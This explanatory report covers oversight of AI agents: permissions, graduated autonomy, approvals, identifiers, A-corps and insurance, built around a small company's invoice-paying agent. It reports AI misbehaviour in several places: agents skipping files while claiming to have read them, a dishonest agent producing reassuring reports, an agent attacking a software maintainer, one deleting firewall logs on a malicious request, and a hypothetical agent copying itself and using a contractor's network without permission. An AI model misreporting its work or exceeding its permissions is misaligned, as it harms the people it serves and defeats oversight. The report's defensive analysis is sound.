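Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, sets limits on an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Salaries and account numbers stay inside the hardware, so the agent never receives them and cannot leak them.

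Narrow permissions can also make an agent less useful. Stability Solutions, another company in the framework, runs 26 agents and gives them as much information as possible, so they can warn engineers when a planned upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. The company limits its public-facing agent much more tightly, and employees read outsiders' messages before the agent receives them.

Limits on access also don't prevent mistakes within those limits. Suppose the invoice company expects to pay $200,000 one night and sets a ceiling of $220,000. The duplicate $18,000 payment would bring the total to only $218,000, so the ceiling wouldn't stop it. A ceiling protects the company from a disaster, but the company needs other checks to catch ordinary errors.

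### Autonomy that grows with a track record

Organisations can start an agent on low-risk work under close supervision and relax the supervision as the agent proves reliable. The agencies call this graduated autonomy and recommend reducing an agent's freedom after failures.

According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first let only its own employees use coding agents, on low-risk systems and without external tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging, tested the agents against attacks and made approvals less mentally demanding. This limited the damage an early mistake could do and gave GovTech time to fix technical problems before a wider release.

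Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status questions | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks |
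| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing |

Dayos says the agent saves $121,000 a year in software licences. IMDA's account of the case gives no error rate, so it shows that the arrangement is workable and cheap, but not how safe it is. The companies also supplied these case studies themselves, and companies with embarrassing results had little reason to volunteer.

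A good record can justify less freedom than people might expect. If an agent has worked *n* nights without a failure, and each night carries the same independent risk, then:

highest plausible failure rate (with 95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Sixty clean nights are therefore consistent with a failure every 20 nights. To rule out a risk above 1 in 200, the figure used in the earlier negligence example, the invoice company would need about 600 clean nights, or nearly 20 months. The provider may well replace the model before then, and the count would have to start again. A night counts as clean only if someone compared the report with the log. Otherwise the company only has a record of reassuring reports, which a dishonest agent could produce as easily as an honest one.

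### Approving, stopping and undoing

CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent built and its engineers use, can read files without approval by default but must ask before editing them or running commands. Permission to edit lasts for one session, while permission to run a type of command can last for the whole project. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has already approved.

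CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in ordinary language. For example, it explains that a long line of code will copy a database, compress the copy and leave the original unchanged. This should help people who cannot read the command. But if the agent's own model writes the explanation, the user is still relying on the agent to describe its own command accurately.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. One of their examples is an agent that installs software updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies would require a person to approve any request to delete logs before the agent could act on it.

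When nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA suggests blocking it by default. This slows some work down, but otherwise the agent would do its riskiest work unsupervised.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent altogether. This can be difficult, because stopping an agent halfway through a job may leave some records changed and others not. The person who can stop the agent must also be willing to do so. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun could have shut it down at any time, but left it running for days after it attacked a software maintainer.

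The agencies recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier version that worked properly. This restores the software, but it does not recover files the agent deleted or money it sent. Recovering files requires a backup that the agent cannot reach, and stopping a mistaken payment requires a delay before the money leaves the account.

### Reporting incidents

When an agent causes harm, a report can help other users avoid the same mistake. The agencies recommend that organisations test their incident response procedures and review cases in which a safeguard worked or a person refused an action. Organisations can learn from these near misses with little harm done. If the invoice company's software caught a duplicate bill before payment, the owner would still want to know why the agent had missed it.

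However, companies may keep quiet because a report could embarrass them or give a claimant evidence. An employee who expects punishment may not report a mistake even internally. Aviation has reduced this problem with a confidential scheme, run by NASA since 1976, that offers pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report unintentional mistakes.

Legal reporting duties cover only some agent failures. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious property damage, to the authorities. An ordinary office agent that pays a bill twice falls well outside this requirement. The company using the agent could still report the failure to its system provider, which may be the only party able to see that many customers have the same problem.

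### Which parts bind anyone

Neither document creates new legal duties. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the Singapore framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The agencies' document contains recommendations and a disclaimer that it is not legal advice.

Voluntary guidance can still affect a legal case. A court deciding whether a company was careless may look at what official bodies recommended, and a customer can write the recommendations into a contract. Crowell & Moring expects compliance requirements to grow, so its *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to build "defensible records of risk mitigation."

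The agencies' most cautious advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August after an incident involving an agent. The advice to organisations may be too strict to become a legal standard soon, because many companies already let agents change live systems and a court might hesitate to call all of them careless. IMDA accepts riskier uses if the organisation limits them properly and decides that the remaining risk is tolerable. Under a reasonable reading of both the agencies' and IMDA's guidance, the invoice agent may match bills but should not be able to pay them alone.

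### Kolt's three principles

A company's internal rules do little for outsiders, who cannot see whether anyone follows them. Kolt approaches this problem through the economics of delegation and the law of agency. People who delegate work have always had to rely on someone who knows more than they do, has to use discretion, and may not be loyal. The usual solutions are to offer incentives, monitor the work and punish misconduct. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, which make decisions nobody can fully interpret and act at great speed and scale.

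Kolt proposes three principles for new technical and legal arrangements. Inclusivity means designing agents to take account of people other than their users. Visibility means people can find out which agents are operating and what they are doing. Liability means rules on who pays when an agent causes harm.

Inclusivity is the most contentious because it can conflict with loyalty to the user. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by trading on a retail website. The user might want the agent to press suppliers as hard as the law allows, while a more inclusive agent might hold back. It is hard to say who should set that balance, and a business may not want an agent that weighs suppliers' interests against those of the business. Visibility is easier to defend, since victims cannot use any liability rule if they don't know whom to sue.

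### Identifiers that lead to a person

An agent identifier is a digital label that links an agent to whoever is behind it. It could work like a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the owner's name without displaying it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system. These identifiers could also carry information such as a record of incidents.

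The technology for identifying agents is still developing. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and recording whether it is acting independently or for a particular person. Many existing login systems are designed for a single human user, so they work poorly for an agent that serves several people with different permissions or starts other agents to do part of its work.

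Identifiers would have been most useful in the Rathbun case, where the victim could not find out who ran the agent. The coding site could have refused contributions from agents without an identifier. But a determined operator could pass an agent off as human, and compulsory identification would expose people with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers. That risk would be smaller if a registry kept the names and released them only under a court order. An identifier also shows only whose agent acted. In the agencies' procurement example, this would not reveal the attacker, who works through an agent that keeps its own trusted identity.

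### Housing agents in special companies

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that tracing an agent to a person will not always be enough. The paper opens with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an agent improve their home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

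The copies in the story could count as one agent because they are identical, or as many because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting AI actor with consistent goals so that the law can direct penalties at it. They think the law will need thick identity when agents work for long periods with little supervision, because punishing an owner cannot prevent everything an agent does without the owner's knowledge.

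One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each official act would need a secure digital certificate, which the owner would give to a managing agent. That agent could pass limited powers to others. Anyone harmed by an act could trace it through the certificate to the A-corp and its owners.

Thick identity would emerge more gradually. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so a managing agent would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid damages that would drain the company's funds. A-corps whose managing agents chose badly would run out of money, leaving those that behave like single actors and respond to legal penalties, whether or not obeying the law was among their agents' goals.

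No evidence from practice supports this part of the argument yet. It also assumes that agents plan carefully for the future, which is hard to reconcile with agents that skip files and claim to have read them. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human, so the proposal would need new law. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

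Limited liability raises a more immediate concern. Shareholders in an ordinary company usually lose only what they invested. If the same were true of A-corps, someone could put a risky agent in an A-corp with $1,000 and leave its victims with little or nothing to collect. Arbel and colleagues say that owners could still be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. That helps, but victims would again face the difficulty of proving carelessness. A law could also require each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance.

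The invoice agent does not need an A-corp, because it has one known deployer, which the second supplier can already sue. A separate company would only help the deployer avoid liability.

### Insurance and certification

Insurance can pay damages that an agent's owner can't afford, and an insurer has a reason to check the agent before covering it. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began combining insurance with inspections in 1866, when boiler explosions were common. Supporters hope insurers can do the same for AI.

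Ordinary business policies may not cover much of what agents do. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to property, while crime insurance covers theft and some kinds of fraud. The invoice company's double payment involved no injury, property damage, theft or fraud. Professional indemnity insurance, which covers clients' claims over mistakes, would be more useful to a bookkeeping firm that ran the agent for others.

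Some insurers are also excluding AI losses from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses more widely. A company that has added an agent since it last renewed its insurance should check whether the policy still covers the work the agent now does.

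Other firms sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than an initial assessment predicted. So an agent that skipped invoices during the assessment could keep skipping them at the same rate without triggering a payment.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of an $18,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect to pay about $180,000 a year. But if all the companies use the same model and an update makes every agent fail together, the insurer could owe $18 million. This risk is real because agent products are concentrated on a few families of models.

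Certification could help insurers decide whom to cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has created AIUC-1, a standard for agents, and links certification to insurance. An older international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, certifies that an organisation has suitable procedures for managing AI, but not that a particular agent does its job. Any certificate based on testing an agent becomes less informative when the provider changes the model.

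The record of cyber insurance is a reason to expect only modest safety gains from insuring agents. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that it had improved companies' security less than policymakers had hoped. Insurers lacked good data on which precautions worked, and they probably know even less about precautions for agents. Boiler risks were easier to assess because an inspector could see a cracked plate.

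### An arrangement for the invoice agent

The small company in the invoice example could sensibly name its proprietor as the agent's owner, because the proprietor can change the arrangement and pay for it. The office manager would do the daily checks, with time set aside for them.

The agent could read invoices and prepare payments but not release them. Each morning, ordinary software would compare the log with the list of invoices, search for repeated bills, and release the payments that passed. The manager would examine the rest and every payment above $10,000. If the software failed to run, no money would leave the account. The agent could draft emails to suppliers but not send them, so the manager would see the promise of a $900 late fee before the supplier did.

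The manager and the proprietor could each cut off the agent's access, and would practise doing so once a year. They would record every near miss and report serious ones to the provider. After 300 nights without a problem, the proprietor might allow bills under $200 from familiar suppliers to be paid immediately, but would withdraw that permission whenever the model changed. The nightly comparison would continue however well the agent performed.

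These invented figures show what the arrangement might cost in a year:

| Measure | Work or price | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietor reviews permissions, problems and insurance | Two hours a month at $60 an hour | $1,440 |
| Software compares the records and searches for repeated bills | $2 a night | $730 |
| Manager checks flagged items, large payments and draft emails | 15 minutes a day at $25 an hour | $2,281 |
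| Manager checks invoices the agent did not open | 50 invoices on each of 36 days, at two minutes each | $1,500 |
| Manager compares a random sample with the bank statement | 15 invoices a week, at two minutes each | $650 |
| IT contractor maintains the limits and runs the shutdown practice | Ten hours at $100 an hour | $1,000 |
| **Total** | | **$7,601** |

The arrangement would pay for itself if it prevented one $18,000 loss every two years and four months. Including the agent's $1,200 fee, the company would spend about $8,800 a year, compared with $73,000 for paying someone to check all 240 invoices every night.

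The table leaves out special AI insurance because an $18,000 loss would hurt this company but probably not ruin it, and the checks should make such losses rare. A bookkeeping firm running the same agent for 100 clients would need professional indemnity insurance without an AI exclusion, because one bad update could lead to 100 claims in a week.

A company with only ten invoices a night would need much less of this. Someone could check all ten by hand in 20 minutes, for about $3,000 a year, and the company might not need the agent at all.
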